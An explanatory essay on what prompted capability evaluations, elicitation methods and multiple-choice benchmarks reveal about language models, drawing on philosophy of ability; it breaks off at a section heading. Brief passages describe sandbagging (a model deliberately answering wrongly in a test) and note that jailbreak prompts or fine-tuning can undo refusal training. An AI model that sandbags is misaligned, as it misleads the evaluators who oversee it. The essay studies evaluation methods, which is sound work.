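# What capability evaluations based on prompted options show about a model's abilities

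## What a prompted test measures

A language model is a computer program that reads and produces text. Developers train it on a very large amount of text, adjusting billions of internal numbers until it predicts well which piece of text comes next, and then train it further to follow instructions. Many models now also handle images and computer code. The prompt is the text that a user or another program gives the model. The reply depends on the prompt, the internal numbers and usually a random draw, so the same model can reply differently to the same prompt.

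A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, such as solve a mathematics problem or find a flaw in a program. Developers run these tests before they release a model, academics run them to compare models, and governments read the results as evidence of risk. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists the components of an evaluation: a task, a specific model and its settings, a set of inputs, a criterion for a good answer, and a metric that turns the graded answers into a number.

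The score gets most of the attention, but a test's inputs and settings often give the model options, hints or tools to work with. In what Carro and colleagues call a closed-ended task, the model picks an answer from a fixed set. In an open-ended task it produces its own answer, though the prompt may still include worked examples, a hint or the name of a method. If the model works as an agent, taking actions and reacting to their results, it is also surrounded by a layer of ordinary software, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) calls the harness and others often call the scaffold. This software feeds the model its prompts, stores its notes and runs tools for it. Each tool it connects, such as a web browser, is one more thing the model can try.

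A prompted option is an answer, method or course of action that the test's input gives the model. A score from a test with prompted options measures how often the model succeeds when given those options. But people usually want to know either the model's capability, meaning what it can do as distinct from what it did on the test, or what it would do for a user who only states a goal.

### Competence and performance

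Linguists have long faced a version of this gap. *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax*, published by Noam Chomsky in 1965, separated competence, a speaker's knowledge of the language, from performance, how the speaker actually uses it. People who know the grammar may still abandon a sentence halfway or forget how a long clause began. Chomsky wrote that performance would directly reflect competence only in an idealized speaker free of memory limits, distractions and slips. Linguists therefore have to infer a real speaker's competence from their performance.

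Developmental psychologists use the distinction between performance and competence to design tests, and Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argued that people who compare humans with machines should do the same. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but in a puppet show they stare longer at an object that floats unsupported than at one resting on a surface. They know something about gravity, but their clumsiness hides it. Accommodating the test-taker can also strengthen the case that a competence is missing. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers never speak, possibly because of their vocal tract, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, with sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the syntax.

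Firestone describes image-recognition networks that confidently label a certain pattern of bars and swirls "crossword puzzle". These networks can answer only with one of their stock labels. When experimenters gave people a short list of labels for patterns of this kind, the people agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict, so the odd labels don't prove that the networks see nothing the way people do. People could choose "crossword puzzle" as the best label on the list without believing that the picture showed one, and hardly anyone would have given that answer in their own words.

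In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) avoid the disputed question of what a language model "knows" by distinguishing performance from competence. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student can pass a test without competence by cheating, or fail despite having it because of panic. Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers readily discount a model's successes as performance without competence, but seldom consider that a model might fail despite being competent. They describe a study by Lakretz and colleagues in which people beat language models at matching subjects to verbs across nested clauses. The people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only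 the task. When Lampinen later added a few examples to the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better.

Offering options can also hide a model's ability. In another case that Millière and Rathkopf discuss, Hu and Frank gave models two sentences, "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied", and asked which was better, 1 or 2. They also compared the probabilities that the models assigned to the two sentences, without asking a question. The two methods gave different results, and comparing probabilities often gave better ones. Answering "1" or "2" requires a model to judge grammar explicitly, and a model that does this poorly can seem not to know the grammar itself.

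### Take-up and success

A prompt can change a score by changing which options the model pursues, or by changing how well it does with them. To keep these apart, sort a model's attempts by the option it pursued, so that every attempt falls under exactly one heading (with "something else" as a heading if need be). Then

$$P(\text{success}\mid\text{prompt})=\sum_{\text{options}}P(\text{model takes up the option}\mid\text{prompt})\times P(\text{success}\mid\text{option taken up})$$

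An option's take-up rate is the probability that the model pursues it. The option's conditional performance is how often the model succeeds once it does. Multiplying the two for each option and adding up the results gives the model's unprompted performance, provided the prompt states the goal but names no method or answer.

A hypothetical model has three methods for a task. Without prompting, it uses method A in 90% of attempts, with 10% success; B in 9%, with 40% success; and C in 1%, with 80% success. Its unprompted success rate is therefore 0.90 × 0.10 + 0.09 × 0.40 + 0.01 × 0.80 = 0.134. If the prompt names B or C, the model uses that method in 95% of attempts and A in the other 5%.

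| Prompt | Take-up of A | Take-up of B | Take-up of C | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names no method | 90% | 9% | 1% | 13.4% |
| Names B | 5% | 95% | 0% | 38.5% |
| Names C | 5% | 0% | 95% | 76.5% |

A tester who has thought only of B will report 38.5%. That is nearly three times the model's score when a user names no method. It also underestimates the best available score, since one more idea would have shown a score about twice as high. Running the test a thousand more times would make the 38.5% figure more precise without correcting either error. A suggestion can also lower the score. If a prompt names A and the model always complies, the score falls to 10%.

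A tester might discover C by chance in unprompted attempts. If the model uses C in 1% of them, the chance that at least one attempt uses it is about 18% for twenty attempts and 63% for a hundred. A tester who reads the transcripts may notice it, but one who looks only at the overall score is unlikely to, since C contributes less than one percentage point. Repetition alone also raises the chance of success. Ten independent unprompted attempts include at least one success 76% of the time (researchers call this quantity pass@10), about the same as the success rate of a single attempt when the prompt names C.

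Conditional performance should be the chance of success given both the option and the prompt. The formula leaves out the prompt, which assumes that naming a method does not change how well the model performs with it. Real prompts can break this assumption. The words "use C" probably don't change C's difficulty, but two paragraphs on how C works may teach the model something. If they raise C's success rate from 80% to 90%, the score rises to 86%, and part of the gain comes from teaching. A prompt can also lower the success rate. Unprompted, the model may use C only on the few problems that suit it. If a prompt pushes it to use C everywhere and the success rate drops to 50%, the score is 48%. Telling such cases apart requires a record of which option the model pursued in each attempt, which the score alone does not provide.

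### Four questions behind one score

People bring at least four questions to a score like 38.5%, and it settles only one of them.

Forecasting how a model will behave with ordinary users, or as an agent working alone, requires knowing how often it would choose option B unprompted. A test that names B cannot measure this rate, because naming the option changes how often the model chooses it.

A prompted test is the right way to measure whether a model can do a task when told how, provided the tester reports what the prompt contained. A user who already knows the standard technique can name it in the prompt, just as the tester did.

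It is harder to tell whether there is a better option, C, that nobody named, because no amount of data about a named option, B, is evidence about C. The tester has to look for C by reading transcripts, asking specialists or letting other people try.

A model may also fail because it did not try. Suppose the prompt names B, but in half of its attempts the model refuses or deliberately answers incorrectly (known as sandbagging). Its score drops from 38.5% to about 19%, the same as for a model that tries every time but succeeds half as often. In the formula, not trying is another option, with a success rate of zero. Better instructions for B would not help much, because the problem is take-up. Some philosophers define a capability as what a system reliably achieves when it tries.

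### Why a success counts for more than a failure

One genuine success shows that both factors in the formula are above zero for some option, meaning the model can take up that option and make it work. A failure could come from either factor, and it has no bearing on options that nobody tried. Concluding from failures that a model lacks an ability means claiming that no prompt would bring it out, but testers try only a few prompts. A correct answer isn't always a genuine success, because a model that picks at random among four answer choices is right a quarter of the time, and one that saw the question in training may repeat the answer without being able to work it out.

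OpenAI turned this reasoning into a working definition when it introduced Codex, a model for writing code. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) counts a model as capable of a task if it has the capacity, possibly a latent one, to perform it. The paper gives two conditions, either of which is enough to establish a capability. The first is that somebody can get the model to do the task by rewording prompts, by fine-tuning (further training on far less data than the original training used), by "model surgery" or by another technique that "harnesses capabilities latent in the model rather than adding new capabilities". The second is that the model is capable of a different task that requires this one. A model that meets neither condition may still have the capability.

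OpenAI's researchers then applied the definition to Codex itself. They wrote solutions with subtle bugs, such as off-by-one errors, for 30 programming problems, and placed three solved examples before each of 158 test problems. Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones, and the gap grew with the size of the model. It also did worse with no examples than with correct ones. Telling it to write correct code despite the earlier bugs helped only a little. The researchers concluded that Codex could have done better, since the same model wrote better code after correct examples. They considered whether buggy prompts might be so unfamiliar that the model really cannot write good code after reading them, but thought this unlikely because the training data from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, contains plenty of such bugs. Their argument is plausible, but it rests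 on a judgement about the training data, and the experiment did not test it.

Successes are stronger evidence than failures, but their advantage has a limit, which Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. The paper considers tests for harmful outputs, but the arithmetic also applies to other abilities. The question is whether a model can produce a certain output under any procedure, and the test gives false positives with probability ε. In Kaur's calculation, a reproduced success multiplies the odds that the model is capable by 1/ε, or by 100 if ε is 1%. A run of failures barely changes those odds if even a capable model would rarely produce the output.

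A test with no harmful outputs can be stronger evidence about how often a model produces them than a test with one. Suppose the model gives a harmful output on either 1% or 0.5% of prompts. By Kaur's figures, 520 prompts without a harmful output shift the odds toward the lower rate by a factor of about 14. One harmful output among the 520 also shifts them toward the lower rate, but only by a factor of about 7, because around five would be expected at the higher rate. If both rates are ten times smaller, no harmful outputs shift the odds toward the lower rate by a factor of only 1.3, while a single one shifts them toward the higher rate by 1.5. A long run of prompts that fail to produce a behavior is therefore decent evidence that the model seldom does it under the prompts used, but poor evidence that it cannot.

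### Elicitation

Testers call any procedure for bringing out a model's best performance elicitation. When the way they test a model leaves the result below what it could do, they speak of under-elicitation. The main methods, roughly from the cheapest to the most invasive, are these:

- rewording or reformatting the prompt;
- adding worked examples of the task;
- asking for step-by-step reasoning before the answer;
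- naming a method, giving a hint or splitting the task into subtasks;
- raising the token budget, the amount of text (counted in word pieces) that the model may read and write in one attempt;
- allowing several attempts and keeping the best one, or the most frequent answer;
- building a scaffold with tools, memory and repeated turns;
- fine-tuning the model on a small set of good solutions;
- reinforcement learning, which scores the model's own attempts and makes the better-scoring ones more likely;
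- model surgery, which changes the model's internal workings directly.

The choice of elicitation method can matter more than the choice of model. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), the evaluation group METR found that on certain agent tasks, changing the elicitation made a much larger difference than changing the model version. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) therefore treats a developer's result as a lower bound on the best a model can do, since outsiders with a better scaffold or more computing power may exceed it, and asks developers to publish their elicitation conditions with the result. The same result may be far too high as a measure of what the model does unprompted, as when the prompted figure was 38.5% and the unprompted figure was 13.4%.

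Stronger elicitation also makes it harder to tell whether a tester has revealed an ability or supplied one. The Codex definition excludes techniques that add new capabilities but gives no procedure for recognizing them. Fine-tuning is the obvious way to add a capability, but a prompt can do it too. If a prompt explains long multiplication in enough detail, a model that could previously only add may start to get products right. A tester worried about misuse can leave open whether the prompt added the ability, because a user with the same instructions would get the same products, but a tester has to settle that question before crediting the model with multiplication.

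## A definition of capability as reliable success when a model tries

If a model multiplies only when given detailed instructions, whether it can multiply depends partly on what "can" means. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) propose that, roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it tried. They adapt an old analysis of what people can do, and devote most of their work to finding a meaning of "try" that fits a computer program.

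Harding and Sharadin define the model as only the trained function, meaning its internal numbers and the way they connect. A query is one instance of the task, such as the pair of numbers 23 and 34, and comes with a criterion for success. They call everything else a background condition, including the wording that turns the query into a prompt, the procedure for drawing a reply from the model's probabilities, hidden instructions from the developer, and filters on the output. A hint or a named method in the prompt is therefore a background condition too. Harding and Sharadin admit that this boundary is largely a convention, and they would count a piece of software as part of the model if it stayed the same in every test.

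### Why success under some conditions is not enough

Harding and Sharadin suggest that most machine learning practitioners use a simpler definition, in which a model can do a task if there are some background conditions under which it reliably does it. They set three requirements for a definition: reliability, a separation of competence from performance, and non-coincidence. The simpler definition fails the non-coincidence requirement.

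Their running example for reliability is Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. A single correct verdict could be luck. Their extreme case is an imaginary model called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every word piece at random. It has a tiny chance of producing any correct answer, but it has almost no real abilities. The reliability required depends on the task. A tester may worry if a model produces a harmful output, such as hate speech, in even one situation.

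A model's competence must be distinguished from its performance, as Chomsky distinguished speakers' knowledge of a language from their use of it. A person who is good at judging vases doesn't lose that ability when the light is poor. Defining capability as reliable success when a model tries allows for this, because a model that fails under one set of conditions may still succeed under another.

The definition does not rule out coincidental success, though. Kevin might have memorised these vases and their labels, or he might be separating worn vases from well-kept ones, which happens to sort the forgeries from the originals. Models do both. McCoy and colleagues showed in 2019 that BERT, an early language model, owed much of its high score on tests of logical inference to crude rules, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Its performance fell on examples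 where the rules gave the wrong answer. Kıcıman and colleagues found that GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard set of questions about cause and effect.

Harding and Sharadin illustrate the problem with one exchange. A user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question, and asks for 23 + 34. The model replies 57, which is the right sum, but nobody would take this as evidence that it can add. If a tester wrote the correct sum into every prompt, the model would get a perfect score, and by the simpler definition it would be able to add.

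Philosophers of human ability have found the same fault in definitions of this type. Schwarz, in *Ability and Possibility* (2020), traces many of their problems to counting even an accidental success as proof of the ability. Mandelkern describes two intuitions that conflict when someone succeeds by a fluke. Ability seems to require control, yet doing a thing seems to show that one can do it. Harding and Sharadin favor the first intuition by requiring that success not be a coincidence.

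### A test for trying

Their own definition keeps the search for favourable conditions but tests only for success when the model tries. A model can do a task if there are some background conditions under which, across queries, it reliably succeeds whenever the best explanation of its output is that it aims at the task. They call meeting this "best explanation" test "trying" for convenience, and say it doesn't matter whether it is really trying.

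A good explanation predicts what would have happened had things been different. A tester can therefore check for trying by altering the input. An output counts as an attempt at the task if it passes on both counts:

- it changes when the tester changes the input in a way that matters to the task;
- it stays the same when the tester changes the input in a way that does not matter.

Suppose a user asks a model for 23 + 34 and it replies 57. If the model is adding, the reply should change when 24 replaces 23, and it should stay at 57 when the question becomes "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" Now suppose the user also tells the model to output 57 whatever the question is. Replacing 23 with 24 leaves the reply at 57, so the model was not trying to add. A better explanation is that it was repeating the requested number, which a tester can confirm by changing the number in the instruction and checking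 that the reply changes to match. If the user instead includes the sum but asks for a random number between 50 and 60, the model might happen to reply 57. Replacing "+" with "plus" would then probably change the reply, even though the sum is the same.

A model can try to do a task and still fail. For example, a model that made every sum one too high would answer 58 for 34 + 23 and 59 for 34 + 24, and it would give the same answers if the questions were reworded. It would pass the test for trying even though its answers would be wrong.

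The test's reliability depends on which changes the tester chooses. A model that multiplied the two numbers instead of adding them would also give a new answer when a number changed and the same answer when only the wording changed. Replacing 23 and 34 with 22 and 35 would expose the error, because the sum stays at 57 while the product drops from 782 to 770. But a tester would think of that pair only after suspecting multiplication. Harding and Sharadin make the general point that to rule out a rival explanation, a tester has to find inputs for which the two explanations predict different answers.

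They list further limits. In translation, nearly every change to the input matters, so there are no irrelevant changes to try. No behavioural test can separate two abilities that would produce the same outputs for every input. They suggest that in such cases researchers may have to examine the model's internal representations and intervene on them.

### The protocol

Harding and Sharadin turn the definition into a procedure with five steps:

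1. Decide what counts as doing the task, and generate many queries.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions, and carry out steps 3 and 4 under each of them.
3. Turn each query into an input for the model and record the output.
4. Apply a test for trying, chosen in advance, and discard the outputs that fail it.
5. If there is a set of conditions under which the model reliably succeeds on the remaining queries, it has the ability. If there is no such set, it lacks the ability.

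Step 4 leaves out the take-up rate, which is how often the model attempts the task, and step 5 considers how well it performs when it does. So a model that almost never attempts a task may still be able to do it. Harding and Sharadin add in a footnote that people often care how frequently a model will do something in practice, and that in those cases evaluators should also measure and report its tendency to try.

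Under the protocol, the model that multiplies only with detailed instructions counts as able to multiply, because the instructions are part of the background conditions and the model's answers depend on the numbers rather than the phrasing. This conclusion follows from where Harding and Sharadin drew the boundary of the model. It doesn't distinguish an ability that the prompt revealed from one that the prompt taught.

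Fine-tuning is different because it changes the model's internal numbers and so, on their view, produces a new model. They still accept the new model's success as indirect evidence about the old one if the fine-tuning was slight compared with the original training. They suggest that the computing power needed to bring out an ability this way could measure how hard it is to elicit.

### What the definition explains

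The definition separates methods that raise scores by getting a model to try the task from those that raise its chance of success when it tries. Harding and Sharadin argue that worked examples in a prompt get the model to try the right task. Given only two numbers, a model might add them, compare them or continue the list, and a few solved sums make it more likely to add them. Asking for step-by-step reasoning doesn't change whether the model tries the task, but it raises the chance of success when the model does.

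Refusal training also affects whether a model tries, but it makes the model less likely to try. It commonly uses reinforcement learning, with scores based on people's judgements of the model's replies, and it makes a model produce hate speech far less often. Harding and Sharadin give four reasons to think that the underlying ability survives. Refusal training involves few updates compared with earlier training, and its usual algorithms penalise large departures from the original model's behaviour. Further fine-tuning easily undoes it, even unintentionally, and "jailbreak" prompts, written to get past refusals, can bring the behaviour back.

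For worked examples and step-by-step reasoning, these arguments about how the methods work rest more on plausibility than on measurement. Examples could also teach a model something about the task, and step-by-step reasoning could change what it attempts. A tester could use the protocol to check for these effects. For instance, 200 of 1,000 outputs might pass the test for trying when the prompt has no examples, and 900 of 1,000 when it does. If the success rate among attempts stayed at 80%, the examples would have changed only what the model tried to do. If that rate rose too, the examples would also have made the model more likely to succeed when it tried.

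Researchers already use a similar distinction. When Zou and colleagues measured how well jailbreak prompts work, they counted a prompt as successful if the model made a "reasonable attempt" at the forbidden task, and used human judgement to decide what qualified. The definition provides a basis for that judgement.

The definition also affects how to compare models. HELM, a large evaluation framework from Liang and colleagues, gives every model the same prompts. Harding and Sharadin think this treats a difference in performance as a difference in ability, because a wording that suits one model may hinder another. They would look for the conditions in which each model performs best. To exclude prompts that give away the answer, they would rely on the test of whether a model is trying.

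### General ability and ability in deployment

Philosophers often distinguish general abilities from specific ones. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010), a trained tennis player miles from any court still has the general ability to serve. She has the specific ability only when she is at the service line with a racket and ball, and so has everything she needs to serve.

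Harding and Sharadin similarly distinguish a model's generic ability from its ability in a particular deployment. If a perfect filter blocks every harmful output before a user sees it, the model keeps its generic ability to produce such outputs, but the model and filter together lack that ability. Conversely, if an auction house shows Kevin only vases he has memorised, he can do that job well without any general ability to detect forgeries. Likewise, a model that only repeats its training data may succeed in a deployment that never presents an unfamiliar question.

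To test an ability in deployment, an evaluator uses queries like those users will send and varies only what users control, which for a website chatbot is usually just the text of the prompt. The test of whether the model is trying should therefore use only changes to the input that could occur in deployment.

### The argument over human ability

The idea that "can" has an implicit "if" goes back at least to David Hume. G. E. Moore gave the best-known modern version in his discussion of free will in *Ethics* (1912), where he suggested that "I could have done otherwise" may mean only "I would have done otherwise if I had chosen to". If so, someone can believe both that every event has a cause and that people could often have acted differently, since a different choice would have been a different cause.

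J. L. Austin attacked this in *Ifs and Cans* (1956). He argued that the "if" in "I can if I choose" does not state a condition. "If I run, I pant" implies that if I am not panting I am not running, but it does not imply that I pant. "I can if I choose" implies that I can, whether or not I choose to, and it does not imply that if I cannot, I do not choose to. Austin compared it with "There are biscuits on the sideboard if you want them", which means the biscuits are there whether or not you want them. He also objected to Moore's step from "could have" to "would have". A man who says he could have walked a mile in twenty minutes if he had chosen is talking about his powers or opportunities, while "would have" is about his strength of character.

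*Agentive Modals* (Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan 2016) adapts another of Austin's examples, in which a skilled golfer misses an easy shot. People will say he was able to make it, yet he tried and failed. A defender of the conditional analysis can answer that he lacked the specific ability on that occasion but kept the general one. Harding and Sharadin avoid the problem by requiring reliable success, so on their definition a model can add even if it gets an occasional sum wrong.

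*The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals* (Kittle, 2023) recounts that later philosophers mostly replaced "choose" with "try", in part because people do some things without first choosing to. This left a difficulty that Roderick Chisholm and Keith Lehrer raised in the 1960s. Lehrer imagined someone with a pathological aversion to red candy, perhaps because it looks like drops of blood, who cannot bring himself to take a piece from a bowl he is offered. It may still be true that he would succeed if he tried, since nothing is wrong with his hands. In a variant, a man in a coma cannot take a walk, but if he tried to, he would be conscious and so would walk. In both cases the conditional is true, but the person lacks the ability because he cannot try.

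In 1967, Chisholm tried to repair the definition by adding a second condition, that nothing already in place is causally sufficient to stop the person from trying. Kittle shows that the two conditions together are still too weak. Suppose a woman named Kasumi is in a prize draw without knowing it, and there is a 0.01% chance that somebody will phone at 1:05 to say she has won a car. If the call came, she could confirm the prize at 1:06. Before 1:05 nothing rules the call out, so Chisholm's conditions hold, but she does not yet have the power to confirm a prize she has never heard of.

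### Practically available acts

Mandelkern and colleagues repair the analysis in another way. They say a person can do something if there is some practically available act such that she would do the thing if she tried to do that act. The act she tries to do can be different from the thing she does. For example, a healthy man can breathe normally for the next five minutes, although trying to would make him breathe oddly. If he tried to work on a paper instead, he would breathe normally without thinking about it.

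As a rule of thumb, an act is practically available to a person if she could reasonably decide on it to achieve the goal, which usually requires her to know that it would do so. Lehrer's man could not reasonably decide to take a red candy, so he cannot take one.

The case closest to a prompted test involves missing knowledge. Lizzie faces a hundred buttons, one of which wins a prize, and she doesn't know which. She can push any button she likes, but "Lizzie can win the prize" is not clearly true. A bystander who knows the answer may still say that she can win, since she only has to push the seventh button. Mandelkern and colleagues call the first reading subjective, because it depends only on what Lizzie knows, and the second objective, because it depends on all the relevant facts. Giving a model a prompt that names the best method is like telling Lizzie which button to push. If the model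 then succeeds, it can do the task on something like the objective reading, but the test doesn't show whether it would have found the method by itself.

Critics doubt that the repair works for people. Kittle changes Lehrer's story so that the man has never noticed his phobia. He can now deliberate and reasonably decide to take a candy, but he still cannot try, and the analysis wrongly implies that he can take one. Kittle also objects that the analysis is circular, because trying is just acting, under a description that leaves success open, so asking whether someone can try repeats the original question about ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the proposal incomplete because it does not explain why taking a candy is available to most people but not to Lehrer's man. Kearl and Wallace (2024), in *Agentive modals and agentive modality*, argue that conditional accounts have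 always taken some basic abilities for granted, and that probably none will succeed.

Definitions of ability in terms of trying must also account for things that cannot try. A lift can carry three thousand pounds, and Mandelkern and colleagues handle this by counting its operator as the one who tries. Kittle replies that an asteroid can cause a mass extinction even if no possible human action would bring it about. Santorio (2025), in *Ability Modals as Causal Modals*, avoids the problem with an account of "can" that does not rely on agency. It requires, roughly, that a state of the subject be causally sufficient for the act. Harding and Sharadin keep the word "try" but define it in terms of outputs, so their account does not require the model to be an agent.

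### Availability as probability

Lehrer's case has a counterpart among models. Suppose refusal training worked so well that no prompt could get a model to attempt hate speech. We would naturally say that training had removed the ability, though it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. Harding and Sharadin doubt that this conditional has a definite truth value, because their notion of trying is so thin. If it does have one, they are willing to adopt the notion of a practically available act.

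For a model that produces text, they propose to measure availability by probability. Some of the texts that a model could output would count as carrying out an act ψ. Call this set of texts $Y_\psi$. Given an input x and background conditions B, the availability of ψ is the total probability of those texts:

$$\text{availability}(\psi\mid x,B)=\sum_{y\in Y_\psi}P(y\mid x,B)$$

An act has zero availability if no text could carry it out. Otherwise, its availability rises with the likelihood that the model does it. The perfectly trained model lacks the ability to produce hate speech because every attempt at it has zero availability under every prompt. An ordinary refusing model keeps the ability, since attempts that have low availability when a user asks outright may have high availability after a jailbreak.

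This removes some of the circularity that Kittle finds in the human case, since a probability involves no prior notion of what the model "can" do. But availability measured this way is very close to a take-up rate. The original definition excluded take-up to separate what a model can do from what it tends to do, whereas the amended one again depends on what the model tends to do.

This definition also makes ability a matter of degree. In the earlier hypothetical case, the model used method C in 1% of its attempts when the prompt named no method and in 95% when the prompt named C. C is surely available in the second case, but it is hard to say whether it is available in the first, and the formula gives no cut-off. A cut-off just above zero would repeat Chisholm's mistake, because under ordinary random sampling almost every text has some probability, and the model would be in Kasumi's position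 with respect to nearly everything. With a high cut-off, the model would count as lacking abilities that a patient user could bring out by asking a few hundred times.

Other accounts of ability leave the same question open. Jaster's "success view", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, ascribes an ability to someone who succeeds in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant situations in which she intends to, but how high is sufficient remains open. Kikkert, in *Ability's Two Dimensions of Robustness*, separates control over an act, which distinguishes ability from luck, from the availability of the act across a variety of circumstances. A model that added perfectly under one peculiar prompt and ignored the sum under all others would have control but very little availability. Harding and Sharadin's definition would still count it as able to add, without qualification.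 A tester would convey more by reporting both quantities. *Just aware enough* (Meertens, Lee and Deroy, 2026) takes a similar approach to awareness in artificial systems, which it treats as a set of abilities, or dispositions to succeed. It compares systems by their profiles across several dimensions instead of giving a single yes or no.

### Discarded outputs

Discarding non-attempts, as step 4 of the protocol requires, can leave very few attempts to judge. If a model tries on only 10 of 1,000 queries and succeeds on 9 of them, its success rate among attempts is 90%, but with only ten cases the true rate could plausibly be from about 60% to 98%. The ten may also be unusual. A model that attempted only the sums that were easy for it would look better at addition than it was. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge this problem and advise against claims about an ability when the model tries on only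 a narrow range of queries.

Their behavioural test creates a less obvious bias. It requires the output to stay the same when only the wording changes, and correct answers are more likely to do that than mistakes. Suppose a model gives the right sum 70% of the time, independently for each wording, and otherwise makes an error that is rarely the same twice. A tester asks every question in three wordings and keeps the cases where all three answers agree. About 34% of the questions remain (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), nearly all with the right answer. The model appears almost perfect because the test counts most of its failed attempts as "not trying". The large number of discarded outputs should make the tester suspicious. To correct the result, the tester would need to recognise attempts whose answers vary with the wording, perhaps by checking whether the wrong answers are close to the right one or by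 reading the model's working.

### Conditions that nobody has tried

Under the last step of the protocol, a model lacks an ability if there is no set of background conditions under which it reliably succeeds when it tries. But the tester has examined only the several sets chosen in step 2, and however many prompts fail, another might succeed. Testing them all is impossible in practice, since a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces allows about 10²³⁵ prompts that are 50 pieces long.

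The definition should not be restricted to standard prompts, because that would bring back the mistake of treating poor performance under one set of conditions as a lack of ability. Kittle describes two people who can each memorise a shuffled pack of cards, Mary only while listening to heavy metal and Marty only while listening to classical music. No single set of normal conditions would reveal both abilities, and a tester who never thought of playing music would find neither. Models likewise differ in the conditions that reveal their abilities.

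An evaluator can still support a claim that a system will not do something by limiting the claim to a particular deployment. Some companies let customers choose only from a fixed menu of questions, which software turns into prompts. If the menu has forty items, an evaluator can run each one many times and conclude with some confidence that the system will not do it in that deployment. With an open chat window, where users can type anything, the evaluator can report only which prompts failed, how many times each was tried and how often the model was trying.

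## Multiple-choice tests, where the answers are printed in the question

In a multiple-choice test, the prompt lists possible answers, one of which is correct. Many of the best-known benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) use this format. MMLU covers 57 subjects with four options per question, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version, has ten. Frederick Kelly introduced the format in 1916 as a quick, objective alternative to grading essays. He later warned that such tests reduce learning to finding shortcuts, as *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) recounts. The paper's own objection is that multiple choice tests whether a model can recognize a correct answer, while people mostly use language models to produce text. Users rarely supply a list that contains the answer when they ask a question.

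### Scoring an item

There are two main ways to score a multiple-choice item. In the first, the prompt lists the options with letters, the model replies, and a program extracts the letter it chose. The program can extract the wrong letter. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) initially used a program that took the last option mentioned in the reply. If a model gave its answer and then explained why the other options were wrong, the program scored one of those options instead. On one test, this error alone created a gap of almost 30 points between a fine-tuned model and the original.

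In the second method, known as cloze scoring, the model sees only the question. Software then computes how probable the model finds each answer as a continuation, and counts the item as correct if the right answer comes out highest. For an answer made of the word pieces $w_1,\dots,w_n$, that probability is

$$P(\text{answer}\mid\text{question})=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(w_i\mid\text{question},w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})$$

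A model's probability for an answer is the product of the probabilities it gives each token. Each of these is at most one, so long answers tend to be less probable than short ones. Comparing answers by probability therefore works best when they differ by a single word.

According to *Models Know Models Best* (2026), models score markedly lower when they answer by letter than with cloze scoring on tasks that ask for the natural continuation of a text.

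### What the list gives away

A student who cannot solve an equation can still try each printed answer in it. A list of options also lets a test-taker recognise an answer they could not have recalled, rule out absurd options, or guess. The wrong answers, which test writers call distractors, may differ from the right one in ways unrelated to the subject.

One MMLU-Pro question shows several of these effects. It asks for the total change in entropy when 14 grams of nitrogen double in volume in a reversible expansion at constant temperature. The reference answer is zero, because the surroundings lose as much entropy as the gas gains. Without the options, Google's Gemma 3 27B calculated only the gas's share, about 2.9 joules per kelvin, and gave that as its answer. With the ten options, it got the same number, which was not listed, and picked the closest one, 3.2. Picking the closest option did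 not help here, but it gives a correct answer whenever that option is right. "0" was also the only option printed without a unit, so a test-taker who knew no physics could have picked it as the odd one out.

### Correcting for guesses

Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and picks at random among m options on the rest. Its expected score s is

$$s=k+\frac{1-k}{m},\qquad\text{so}\qquad k=\frac{s-1/m}{1-1/m}$$

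If a model guesses at random among four options whenever it doesn't know the answer, a score of 70% implies that it knows the answers to 60% of the questions. Out of 100 questions, it knows 60 and guesses 10 of the other 40 correctly.

If the same model can always rule out two of the four options, it guesses between the remaining two, so m becomes 2. The same 70% score now implies that k is only 40%, with half of the other 60% answered correctly by luck, but the score alone can't show which value of k is right.

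The correction can also err in the other direction. Test writers design wrong options to attract people with a common misconception, and a model with that misconception will do worse than chance on those questions. If the model is confidently wrong on 10% of the questions and guesses among the four options on the others it doesn't know, a score of 70% implies k is about 63%.

Adding options makes lucky guesses less likely. A model that can answer 60% of the questions and guesses at random on the rest would score 70% with four options, 65% with eight and about 61% with 32. *LEXam* (2025), a benchmark built from law exams, tested seven models on the same legal questions with 4, 8, 16 and 32 options, and accuracy fell significantly as the number of options grew. A steeper fall than random guessing accounts for would suggest that a model had been relying on elimination, which gets harder with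 more wrong options.

Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, used the correction for guessing to estimate how much of a model's score luck could explain. They gave models 670 atmospheric science problems in two formats, one with four options and one where the model had to write a program that computed the answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the right letter 94.5% of the time, or 92.7% after the correction. Its programs came within 5% of the reference answer on only 60.0% of the problems. Allowing errors of up to 20% raised this only to 61.9%, so neither luck nor rounding explains the gap.

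Faulty answer keys explain part of the gap. Ran and colleagues flagged problems in 19 of the 67 templates behind the questions, and removing those templates reduced the corrected gap from 20–39 points, depending on the model, to 12–27. Another part arises because models often did what Gemma did, calculating the same wrong value in both versions and selecting the nearest option when they had options. Having to write a working program may also exaggerate the gap for the weakest models, but the stronger ones did about as well with programs as with prose on a separate set of problems.

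### Answering without the question

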